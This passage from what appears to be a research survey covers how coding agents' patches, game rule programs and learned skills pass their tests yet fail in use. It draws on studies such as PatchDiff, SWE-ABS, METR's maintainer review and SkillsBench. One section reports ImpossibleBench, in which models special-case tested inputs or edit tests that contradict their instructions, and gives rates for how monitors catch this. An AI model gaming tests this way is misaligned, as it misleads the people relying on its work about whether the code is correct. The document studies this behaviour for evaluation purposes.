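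Wang and colleagues applied this to 877 patches that had passed the benchmark, written by three of the best agents at the time. They also ran every test in each project, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when fixing the issue.

| Agent | Patches that passed the benchmark | Failed when all developer tests ran | Behaved differently from the developers' patch | Different, but missed by all developer tests |
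|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 74 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 60 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 | 215 |

The full set of developer tests exposed 7.8% of the patches as wrong. PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6%, and on average 82.7% of these suspicious patches had passed all the developer tests. Some of them may still be correct, because two correct programs can differ on inputs that the issue never mentions. Two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences in the 133 patches they could be tried on, while PatchDiff found differences in 56 of them. Much of this gap arose because the generators had trouble running on these projects at all.

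The researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behaviour in question. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developer tests. If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 suspicious patches were certainly wrong. Adding 23 patches that failed developer tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff gives 97, or 11.0% of the 877. The agents' success rates would then be too high by 6.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 6.2).

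The undecided patches make this estimate very uncertain. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% instead of 11%. Wu and colleagues therefore use only the direct counts and treat the overall estimate as conditional on the sample.

One of the wrong patches is a clear workaround. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user tried to create a point with coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off, and got an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The check for imaginary coordinates used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. That function returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as true even though the imaginary part was zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The user's command then worked,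 but SymPy also accepted points with truly imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. PatchDiff found the fault by creating such a point.

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported issue but broke something else. Six solved the issue for only some of the inputs it covered, three made unrelated changes that caused faults, and two contained plain errors. One of the last two tried to catch an exception whose name the program had never defined, and passed because no test reached that line. In 8 of the 22, the fault came from added behaviour that had no counterpart in the developers' patch.

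### Stronger tests and human reviewers

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) repeated this kind of evaluation on a larger scale. It used language models to write more tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests targeted code near each patch and deliberately faulty patches that the old tests had accepted. They rejected 19.8% of the patches from the 30 best agents (2,184 of 11,041). TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model dropped from first place to fifth, as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

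One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out that conversion. They passed the original tests because the only password in those tests was already text, but they fail for a user whose password is stored as a number.

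New tests can also be too strict and reject correct code. According to Wu and colleagues, SWE-ABS found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that depended on details of the developers' patch, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. The 19.8% figure therefore depends on the reliability of the remaining tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines the same fault in the original benchmark.

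Maintainers of open-source projects read a patch before accepting it, even if it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes such a review (a "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches from five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. It didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for differences in judgement.

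Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers rejected patches for poor style as well as for failing to solve the issue or breaking other code, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have overtaken.

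### An incomplete specification

A wrong repair can pass its checks for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The first is that, in many cases, nobody has specified the right behaviour. A test suite is a list of inputs with expected outputs, and *Automatic Programming* (2024) points out that any such list is an incomplete specification of what a program should do. Its example is a program that classifies triangles, with six tests: one invalid triangle, one equilateral, three isosceles and one scalene. A program that only stored those six inputs and their answers would pass all six tests but couldn't classify any other triangle.

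Everyone knows the missing answers for the triangles, but nobody could infer the answers for the 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study from their issues. In one issue, a program could not save figures from Matplotlib, a plotting library, to a file. The agent's patch left out the object that draws the figure on the screen and set it to "none" on loading. The developers' patch kept the object available after loading. The issue didn't specify either behavior, so someone has to decide which is right before more tests would help. An agent could ask the user or state its assumption in the code.

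### Overfitting without intent

In other cases the right behaviour is clear enough, but the model handles only the cases it has considered. In the Django patches, the models overlooked passwords that were not text, and nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead anyone. The benchmark's tests were hidden, so the models could not have tailored their patches to them. But agents can also overfit to the example in an issue, just as GenProg overfitted to its tests. The SymPy patch, for instance, made the one command in the report work. The students in Smith and colleagues' study also overfitted, although they could see only how many of their instructor's hidden tests they passed.

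New cases can expose this kind of mistake, provided that they differ from the ones the model worked from.

### Satisfying the test against the specification

A model can also recognise that a test contradicts its instructions and satisfy the test anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by altering tests so that they conflict with the written task. One version changes a single expected value, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, report faulty tests and not modify them. A correct solution fails the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often a model violated the specification.

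GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with a changed value. The rate may be lower there because a short problem leaves less doubt about the right answer than an issue in a large project.

These rates include both special-casing, which means writing code that treats the tested inputs differently from all others, and changes to the tests themselves. With one changed value, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. A pass does not always prove intent, because when only one value is wrong, a model might trust the test and misread the specification. Contradictory tests leave much less room for an innocent explanation, so the 54% is stronger evidence of deliberate behaviour.

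The instructions made a large difference on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test, while o3's rate was still 33% under the stricter prompt. The loosest prompt asked the models both to follow the specification and to pass all tests, which was impossible, but both models' rates stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the demand to pass all tests. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

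The experiment also let models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests. This raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the pass rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Repeated feedback therefore increased both honest repairs and violations.

Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person was more effective for some of them. It cut GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Having another model read the records afterwards was less dependable, catching 86–89% of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

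### When later code builds on a workaround

A workaround becomes harder to remove once other code depends on it. Suppose someone notices that the clinic ranking puts closed clinics first, and a model repairs the ranking by leaving out every clinic with an average of 0. This removes the closed clinics, but it also removes any clinic where nobody had to wait, whose average really is 0 and which should come first. If a model then corrects the original function to return "no data" for an empty log, the ranking program may crash because it can only handle numbers.

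Coding agents have similar trouble when they extend a program to meet a series of new requirements. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each built a small server in six stages. At the third stage, Claude's version rejected a type of file content that the requirements allowed, and it passed seven fewer tests than Codex's. The gap was still seven tests two stages later, because the new features relied on the check that rejected this content.

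A stricter check can instead reject input that the program still has to accept. While building a backup program, GPT-5.3 Codex added a rule that every backup schedule must specify a destination, to meet a new requirement. Schedules from the earlier stages had no destination, so 28 tests that covered them failed.

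## Rule models that pass their tests and still lose games

Code world models, which are programs that simulate a game's rules, are the cleanest setting for studying code that passes its tests and fails later. Because a game has complete rules, researchers can compare a program's predictions with the real game to find exactly where it goes wrong, then have an agent use the program to play and see whether the errors matter. The studies of software patches often could not settle whether a patch was right, because the issue report didn't specify the correct behaviour.

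### From recorded moves to unit tests

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten games. For each one, the model received the rules as text and the records of five played games. It wrote Python functions that update the state after a move, list the legal moves, assign rewards and detect the end of the game.

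The system then turned every recorded transition (one move with the states before and after it) into unit tests, which automatically check that the program predicts the recorded state, reward and legal moves without crashing. Transition accuracy is the share of these tests that pass. Gemini used the error traces to repair the program until every test passed or it reached the limit of 500 calls. As in AutoHarness, Thompson sampling chose which version to rewrite next.

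To play, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search planner on the finished program. Before each move, the planner simulates 1,000 continuations inside the program, increasingly favoring moves that have turned out well so far. It never checks these simulations against the real game, so it acts on whatever the program predicts.

Lehrach and colleagues checked for overfitting on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games, in which some players moved at random and others used a planner with the true rules. The programs scored 100% in four of the five games without hidden information and 99.93% in the fifth, backgammon. In a chess-like game the team had invented, the agent played about evenly against the same planner with the true rules, winning 67 games, losing 60 and drawing 73.

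Backgammon is the exception here too. In the detailed results, the agent won only 15 of 200 games against the planner with the true rules, although Lehrach and colleagues write in the main text that neither side clearly wins at any of the games. They do not explain the losses. The rule model may have the dice probabilities wrong, since the unit tests they describe check states, observations, rewards and legal moves but not the probabilities of the rolls. A mistake in a rarely used rule could also be the cause.

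Wins over weak opponents can hide such problems. The agent won all 200 backgammon games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played without a program, but Gemini forfeited every one by failing to give a valid move. In the card game Gin rummy, the program still failed about a fifth of its own training tests after 500 calls. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true rules but still beat Gemini, which forfeited almost every game.

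In Hand of war, another invented card game, transition accuracy was a poor guide to how well the agent played. Players can't see all the cards, so the agent also needs an inference function, which works out what the hidden cards could be. Lehrach and colleagues tried two kinds. With the first, transition accuracy on new games was 98.1%, but the agent lost more often than it won against an opponent that moved at random (66 wins and 119 losses). With the second, transition accuracy was 97.8%, and the agent won more often than it lost (122 wins and 52 losses). The first kind of inference function passed 94% of its own tests on new games, and the second passed all of them.

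### One wrong rule among thousands of correct predictions

A program can be almost perfectly accurate about a game's rules and still play badly. For example, it might get everything right except that, when the game ends after a fixed number of moves, it calls the result a draw instead of a win for the player with more pieces.

Random players usually blunder long before the limit. If their games average 30 moves and 2 in 100 reach the limit, the program predicts 2 of every 3,000 transitions wrongly, for an accuracy of 99.93%. In a test of 40 random games, the probability that none reaches the limit is 0.98^40, or about 45%, and in that case the program scores 100%.

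Good players blunder less, so more of their games reach the limit. If their games last 50 moves on average and 40 in 100 reach the limit, then 100 games contain 5,000 transitions and 40 wrong predictions. Accuracy is still 99.2%, but the program is wrong about the result of 40% of the games. Suppose a planner that relies on it loses three quarters of those 40 games and half of the other 60. It loses 60 games in 100, while a planner with the right rules would lose 50.

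Testing on good players' games therefore helps only if the check takes individual errors into account. A 99% threshold would accept this program on either set of games, while a 100% threshold would reject it on the good players' games.

### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this situation with real games and found no problem in its first experiments. GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model used full rules and 40 random games to write programs for a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the board game Trike and the chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' study. Every program that passed its tests was also correct, or very nearly correct, in the positions that a planner visited. Aguilar Martín also compared a program for ordinary tic-tac-toe with the true game on all 16,167 possible transitions and found no relevant error.

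It was also hard to invent a rule that random games would miss and that would still matter. Aguilar Martín tried six, five of them in Connect Four:

| Extra rule | Random games it decides | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four: whoever fills the board wins | 0% | none |
| Connect Four: four in a row using a corner loses | 3% | weak |
| Connect Four: filling the top centre wins | 12% | strong |
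| Connect Four: three stacked in the centre wins | 23% | strong |
| Connect Four: a two-by-two square wins | 38% | strong |
| Chess-like game: infantry reaching the far side wins | 75% | strong |

In this small set, any result a planner could force also came up in random play. Forty random games would almost certainly include each of the four strong rules.

The chess-like game offered a way round this. Good players often manoeuvred until the limit of 100 moves, which 43% of their games reached, compared with 3% of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win at the limit to the player with more pieces, instead of a draw. It decided 2.5% of random games. Aguilar Martín reports that it also decided about half of the games between planners, but that seems too high, because the tiebreak applies only to games that reach the limit, and the paper's own measurements of the share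 that do range from 28% to 43%.

GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from the full rules and 20 from rules without the tiebreak. Each program's test was 40 random games. For each program that passed, a planner using it played against the same planner using the true rules. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Rules the planner used | Programs that passed | Score against the true rules |
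|---|---|---|
| True rules | not applicable | 49.5% |
| Hand-written rules without the tiebreak | not applicable | 40.4% |
| Program written from the full rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |
| Program written from rules without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |

The hand-written version differs from the true game only in the missing rule, so it isolates that rule's effect. Over 2,400 games, it scored 9.1 percentage points less than the true rules. GPT-5.4-mini's programs did worse, probably because they had other small faults. Even the programs it wrote from the full rules scored slightly below even.

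In ten of the 20 samples, at least one game ended with the tiebreak, and all ten programs failed the test. In the other ten samples, no game ended that way, and nine programs passed with 100%. By the sampling argument from the clinic example, a 40-game test should include no tiebreak 36% of the time, and an 80-game test about 13%. A larger test reduces this risk quickly, but the risk is higher when the rule applies less often. With a limit of 140 moves, the tiebreak decided only 0.67% of random games, so a 40-game test would include no tiebreak 77% of the time.

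Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare in random play and important in good play. The experiment shows that a program with perfect transition accuracy can lose steadily, but not how often this happens with rules that weren't chosen for the purpose.

### Why planners reach positions that random players don't

One reason is that a random player soon makes a fatal mistake, so its games end early and the records contain few late positions. In the chess-like game, random games lasted 32 moves on average, while games between planners lasted 52.

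A planner also uses the program to simulate many positions that never occur in the game, and an error in any of them can change the move it chooses. Without the tiebreak, the program scores the game as a draw at the limit. A planner that is one piece behind therefore plays towards the limit, where it will actually lose, and a planner that is one piece ahead doesn't find that it can win by waiting.

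The search can make this worse. A planner chooses the moves with the best predicted results, so it favours positions that the program rates too highly. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Aguilar Martín built an extreme case by hand, a game called Beacon. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must survive eight turns. On each turn, the player chooses between two moves, one of which is safe while the other loses at once. The safe move depends on the player's type, so the moves reveal the type to the opponent. Players who survive then guess each other's type. Two players who know the rules always reach the guessing stage, while two random players reach it about once in 65,536 games.

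The faulty program for Beacon inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it reversed the inference. A test on 2,000 random games made 8,156 checks and found no errors. The faulty program then lost all 1,200 games against the correct program, although two correct programs always draw. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner with the true rules, the test found four errors and rejected the program. One such game was enough because every well-played game of Beacon reaches the faulty round, but this will rarely be true of ordinary games.

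Beacon's fault was in its inference function, which a test of transitions never calls. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín asked GPT-5.4 to program a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but left that rule out of the instructions. The program scored 100% on transitions, since the moves work as usual, but its function for computing what a player can see was right in only 2% of cases. More recorded moves would not have exposed this error, because the test compared only the full state of the board.

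### Probes that cover every branch

A branch is one of the paths through a set of rules, such as the one followed when a queue is empty. A branch-covering test includes at least one case for every branch, even those that rarely come up in ordinary runs. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with ordinary rollouts.

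One of the small simulated worlds is a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. At certain steps, the number of bugs rises by the debt divided by four, rounded down. This adds nothing while the debt is below four, so a run whose debt never reaches four looks the same as a run in a world without the rule.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a program for this world from the rule text alone. The program scored 100% on both the branch-covering probes and probes with values ten times larger. A memoriser built for comparison stored 10,000 transitions from random play and looked up the most similar one for each new situation. It reproduced all 8 ordinary rollouts exactly but scored 30% on the branch-covering probes. A small neural network trained on the same transitions scored 50% on those probes and 0% on the probes with larger values.

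The memoriser contains no rules, yet its rollouts are perfect, so a program can pass a test that repeats familiar situations without having the right rules. This is a stronger warning than the tiebreak experiment, where the program was right almost everywhere. However, the worlds are tiny, and a memoriser would have much more trouble reproducing whole games of chess.

Schwoebel and colleagues could write these probes because they had written the rules themselves. A tester without the true rules might instead test every branch of the synthesised program, but this can't reveal a branch that the program lacks, such as one for the tiebreak.

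### Rules from a text and rules inferred from runs

Schwoebel and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model write a program from 1,000 recorded transitions, without the rule text. They gave the other two methods the same data. The table shows each method's accuracy on the probes.

| Method | Information | Ordinary values | Values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written from rules | Rule text, no transitions | 100% | 100% |
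| Program inferred from runs | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Memoriser | 1,000 transitions | 17% | 0% |

The rules that the inferred program got right also worked for larger numbers, which gave it one advantage over the neural network. But the program recovered less than half of the behaviour in the probes. Two larger models did no better, scoring 33% and 43%.

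Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the random runs lacked the necessary information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the program from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 33%, got about 10% of the transitions it had seen wrong, as well as cases missing from the runs.

Another experiment supports their view better. A simple procedure tried to identify the true rule among 108 candidates by taking actions and eliminating candidates that made wrong predictions. With random actions, it never identified two of the five rules tested, because the debt rarely rose high enough. When it chose the actions that would best separate the remaining candidates, it needed 11.2 transitions on average.

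Recorded examples can also fail to correct a written rule. Aguilar Martín tried to teach two sizes of GPT-5.4 the missing tiebreak by showing them 200 random games at the start and new ones after every rewrite. The games almost certainly included the tiebreak, but none of the 40 programs the models wrote did. The experiment was partly at fault, because its error messages were cut short and left out the correct result. After Aguilar Martín fixed this, all 12 new programs still lacked the tiebreak, though nine got everything else right.

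When the instructions included the tiebreak, the model implemented it on the first attempt. A few trials with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern. In one trial, Claude examined the failed cases and decided that its draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

That comment reveals a weakness in the experiment. The written rules gave a draw at the limit, which the examples contradicted, and a model told to implement a specification has some reason to follow it. The results show that these models didn't override incomplete rules, but they don't show that the models could never infer a tiebreak. Without any rule text, GPT-5.4's programs for the chess-like game and Trike failed their tests in all ten attempts, but in that case the model had to infer every rule at once.

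The two studies suggest that code inferred from rollouts needs different checks from code written from a text. Code inferred from rollouts is most likely to be wrong about whatever was rare in them. Code written from a text can handle a rare rule as easily as a common one, because each takes up a sentence or two, but it will lack any rule that the text omits. A weak model can also misread a complete text. Schwoebel and colleagues' admission check ran each program in a sandbox and looked for impossible states. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model, the check accepted every program, but none was right on every branch.

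### Reading the environment's source code

An environment does whatever its source code specifies, so the code is the most complete statement of its rules. If missing rules are the main problem, an agent that can read the source should need few or no trial runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. The agent read the source and wrote policies that received only the ordinary observations during play.

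The clearest test is BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. Without any recorded demonstrations or trial runs, the policies succeeded in every test episode on all six tasks. The best of six methods that learned from a full set of demonstrations averaged 65%. Demonstrations did not improve the policies, which averaged 98.8% with 256 of them.

The results were much weaker for simulated bodies and hands that need precise continuous control. The agent also had recorded data for these tasks, but its policies averaged 59.9 points on nine walking and running tasks, against 80.6 for the best learning method. On six tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4 against 34.8. The simulators' source contains the laws of motion but not the sequence of forces that makes a body walk.

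These results fit the distinction between stated and inferred rules, with two reservations. Zhang and colleagues measured whether policies succeeded and did not test predictions of the next state, so a policy could succeed even if some rule was misunderstood. BabyAI is also a public benchmark that GPT-6 Astra may have known from training. Zhang and colleagues do report that the agent wrote better policies with access to the source than without it.

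Reading the source doesn't keep fitted constants out of the code either. In one of the policies for the video game StarCraft, a unit retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after the unit's last attack. The policy played well with these distances, but they suit the speeds and weapon ranges of one version of the game.

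## What happens when stored code is used elsewhere

An update to StarCraft could make the policy with the fixed retreat distances play worse, even if the policy's code stayed the same. Any stored code can have this problem, because it is stored to be used on other occasions.

### What changes between writing and reuse

The next task may contain inputs unlike those in the recorded runs. A website's designers may rename a button, or a new version of a software library may return its results in a different order. Another model may pass the skill a date in a different format. Other skills may run first and leave the environment in a state that the skill never started from in those runs. Agent Skill Induction, for example, could reuse some of its programs on a new website but had to update others.

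Such changes affect executable code and written instructions differently. A renamed button can stop a program, while a model following instructions will probably still click it but may skip an important step. Results for one kind of skill therefore apply only partly to the other, and most of the large studies tested instructions.

### When one skill's result is another's starting point

Suppose the clinic's agent chains two skills. The first, `fetch_log`, downloads the log for a given day, and the second is the original `average_wait`. Their triples are

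{the archive covers that day} fetch_log {a log for that day is on disk}

{the log has at least one row, in minutes} average_wait {the result is the mean wait in minutes}

The chain is correct if the postcondition of `fetch_log` implies the precondition of `average_wait`. It doesn't, because a log on disk that is empty or in seconds satisfies the postcondition but not the precondition. The pair therefore fails on every public holiday, even if each skill passes all its own tests.

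Long chains also accumulate ordinary failures. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Retrying helps if the failures are random. If an agent notices every failure and retries once with the same chance of success, each step's failure rate falls from 5% to 0.25% (0.05²), and the chain succeeds about 97.5% of the time. But retrying doesn't help when two skills are incompatible, since the log is still empty on the second attempt.

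The 60% figure can be too low or too high. If all ten steps fail on the same 5% of days, the chain succeeds on the other 95%. But a web skill that succeeds in 95% of trials from a fresh browser may fail every time it follows a skill that leaves a pop-up window open. The chain's reliability depends on how often each step succeeds from the states that earlier steps leave behind, which tests of single skills don't measure.

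### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills, which were instruction files that could come with scripts and examples. The 84 tasks came from eleven fields and included estimating flood risk and building a pivot table in a spreadsheet. Each task ran in an isolated container, and a fixed script tested the result. Seven combinations of model and agent software, with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task five times under each condition.

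With skills that people had selected and reviewed, the average pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, possibly because models already know more about programming. Agents did worse with skills on 16 of the 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task that involved merging category trees.

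These skills had passed a stricter admission check than most. They had to apply to a whole class of problems and could not contain file names, constants or exact command sequences from the test tasks, which ruled out many of the hidden preconditions that agents carry over from their runs into code. In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues give the benchmark's skills an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, and call their setting optimistic.

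The later version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of newer models and agent software, with an average gain of 16.6 points. The gain also depends on the agent software. With the skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative, although its pass rates without skills were nearly the same (43.0% and 42.1%). The two versions' averages, 16.2 and 16.6, don't show whether skills became more useful, because the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the 87-task set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks had changed too.

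### Skills that agents write before trying the task

SkillsBench also tested having agents write down useful procedures for themselves before starting a task. Across the five combinations tested, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than without any skill. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points, and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6.

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench* that agents in SkillsBench had to write their skills before attempting the task or seeing a verifier's verdict. Voyager and SkillWeaver, by contrast, stored code after an agent had tried it. The SkillsBench result is therefore evidence about how well models can write down what they already know, but it provides little evidence about skills learned from rollouts.

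In the later version of SkillsBench, one agent wrote the skill in a separate session, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with it. The pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points in the three combinations tested. The objection still applies, because the first agent could inspect the task's files but was told not to solve the task.

Li and colleagues also examined some of these runs in detail. In ten of twelve runs with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the skill, so the skill's contents can't have caused the result. In some of the Claude Code runs, writing the skill took up so much of the session that the agent didn't finish the task.

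When agents did use their skills, an error in one could decide the outcome. A skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass off by a factor of about a thousand. The clinic's function similarly assumed that times were in minutes, but it left that assumption unstated. The human-reviewed version of the mass skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept answers based on millimetres as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.

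The best result for a self-written skill came from a task about stopping a web page's layout from shifting. The first agent worked in the sandbox used for grading, and its skill named the faulty components and listed the page elements the test would check. The skill solved this task but would have been of little use on another website.

### Skills learned from earlier attempts

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written skill still works when the details of a task change. It used 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, and 100 variants with different data, numbers or wording. For each task, a model wrote a skill from the instructions and one example. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skill on all of that task's variants.

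The agent solved 10.2% of the variants without a skill and 74.5% with skills written by people. All four methods of generating skills helped on average, and the best raised the success rate to about 39%, closing about 45% of the gap. On some open-ended tasks, though, the generated skills made the agent perform worse.

Zhong and colleagues also tested having a model write the skill in a single pass, without trying the task. With one of the six writing models, this raised the success rate to 30.3%, so the cold start can't be the whole reason for SkillsBench's negative result. The choice of tasks is probably another reason, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent failed at least half the time without a skill. That left more room for a skill to raise the success rate and less room to lower it.

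The generated skills improved over successive rounds when a "teacher" model that could see the human-written skills answered the agent's questions after failed attempts. Agents that reviewed only their own runs did not improve with more rounds, and their skills drifted from the task.

SkillEvolBench tests larger changes. It has 30 families of six tasks, with each family built around one procedure. The agent attempts three of the tasks, and after each eligible attempt a model may write or revise a skill using a summary of the run and the verifier's feedback. The skill library is then frozen, and the agent attempts the other three tasks, which are harder. One places the procedure inside a broader request, another includes a tempting shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and the third requires several skills together. The verifiers run hidden tests and check for hard-coded constants, swallowed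 exceptions and skipped validation.

The table gives average success rates over ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column shows the rates when the agent received summaries of its earlier runs instead of a skill.

| Tasks | No memory | Skills learned from runs | Summaries of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three, repeated with the frozen library | 40% | 44% | 48% |
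| Broader request | 38% | 37% | 42% |
| Tempting shortcut | 44% | 38% | 45% |
| Several skills together | 22% | 21% | 26% |

The skills helped on the tasks they came from but not on new ones. The drop was largest where a shortcut was available, which is also where a workaround would be easiest to mistake for a solution. These skills came from a first attempt and later failures. When the model instead revised its skills after every attempt, average success on the new tasks rose from 32% to 35%, about the same as with no memory. Each model faced only 30 tasks of each kind, so one task changes its result by 3.3 points, and small differences between models mean little.

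The advantage of the run summaries is more informative because it appears in every row. Lei and colleagues conclude that condensing a run into a skill discards details that are useful later. One reason may be that the model writing the skill has to decide which details are incidental before it sees the next task, whereas an agent with the summary can decide afterwards.

The problem remained when Lei and colleagues also required every revision to add or update a script, reference file or other resource, a setup closer to stored code. Average success on new tasks was then 1.1 points lower than with no memory, and Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. Combining skills was hard under every condition. On data-processing tasks, agents succeeded 69.8% of the time when they had to resist a shortcut, but only 4.5% of the time when they had to combine skills.

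### Why the studies disagree

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, took skills from a different source. Their system, Code2Skill, turned code from 19,769 popular GitHub repositories into about a million written records of procedures, with the conditions and limits of each. Models that retrieved these records averaged 47.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 42.9% without them, and did better in 57 of 72 comparisons. The results of these studies look contradictory until one compares what each of them tested:

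| Study | Source of the written skills | Test tasks | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People | Tasks matched to the skills | +16.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Agents, before any attempt | The same task | −1.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Models, best of four methods | Variants of the same task | About +29 |
| Lei and colleagues | Models, after attempts and verdicts | Harder related tasks | −2.6 to +0.4 |
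| Tong and colleagues | Existing software | Public benchmarks | +5.0 |

One difference is how closely the test tasks resemble the material the skill was made from. Most of a procedure still works when the numbers in a task change, but a broader request or a shortcut can make part of it wrong.

The admission checks also differ. Code2Skill gives each record to a model that has not seen the original code and asks it to recreate that code. A second model compares the result with the original, which exposes missing steps and invented conditions. This comparison tests whether a record matches its source, so a fault in the source can pass into the record. Human annotators judged 92% of the descriptions in the final collection accurate. In SkillEvolBench, the verifier judges the agent's attempt before the model writes the skill, so the verdict does not apply to the skill.

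How the skill reaches the agent also matters. SkillsBench supplied suitable skills with each task, but in ordinary use an agent has to find one in whatever library is installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises existing evidence on these grounds and proposes to compare hand-picked skills with automatic selection, with and without memory from earlier work. The paper describes the design but does not yet report results.

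Stronger models don't consistently gain more or less. In the later SkillsBench results, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1 points, while GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4. Zhong and colleagues also found that stronger models did not reliably write better skills. No study varied all these factors together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Tong and colleagues argue that skills derived from an agent's runs depend on the model, tools and harness that produced them. In their comparison on seven benchmarks, Code2Skill averaged 49.5%, while three collections of skills derived from runs averaged 27.9% to 32.8%. This fits their argument, but the sources of the skills also differed in other ways, and the team was testing its own system.

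### Robot programs without ready-made functions

The evidence on executable code comes mostly from robots and games. Gao and colleagues used CaP-X, a framework for testing models that write robot programs, to compare twelve models at several levels of abstraction. At a high level, a program might call one ready-made function to grasp an object, while at a low level it has to work out the positions and movements itself. Their main finding was that success fell sharply once the functions designed by people were removed.

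Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to programs that get an object's position from a vision function and act on it without checking it. If the position is slightly off, the error affects every later step and may become visible only at the end. A well-designed function can handle some of this itself, for instance by checking the position again before closing the gripper. Without such a function, the model has to write code that makes sure the position is accurate.

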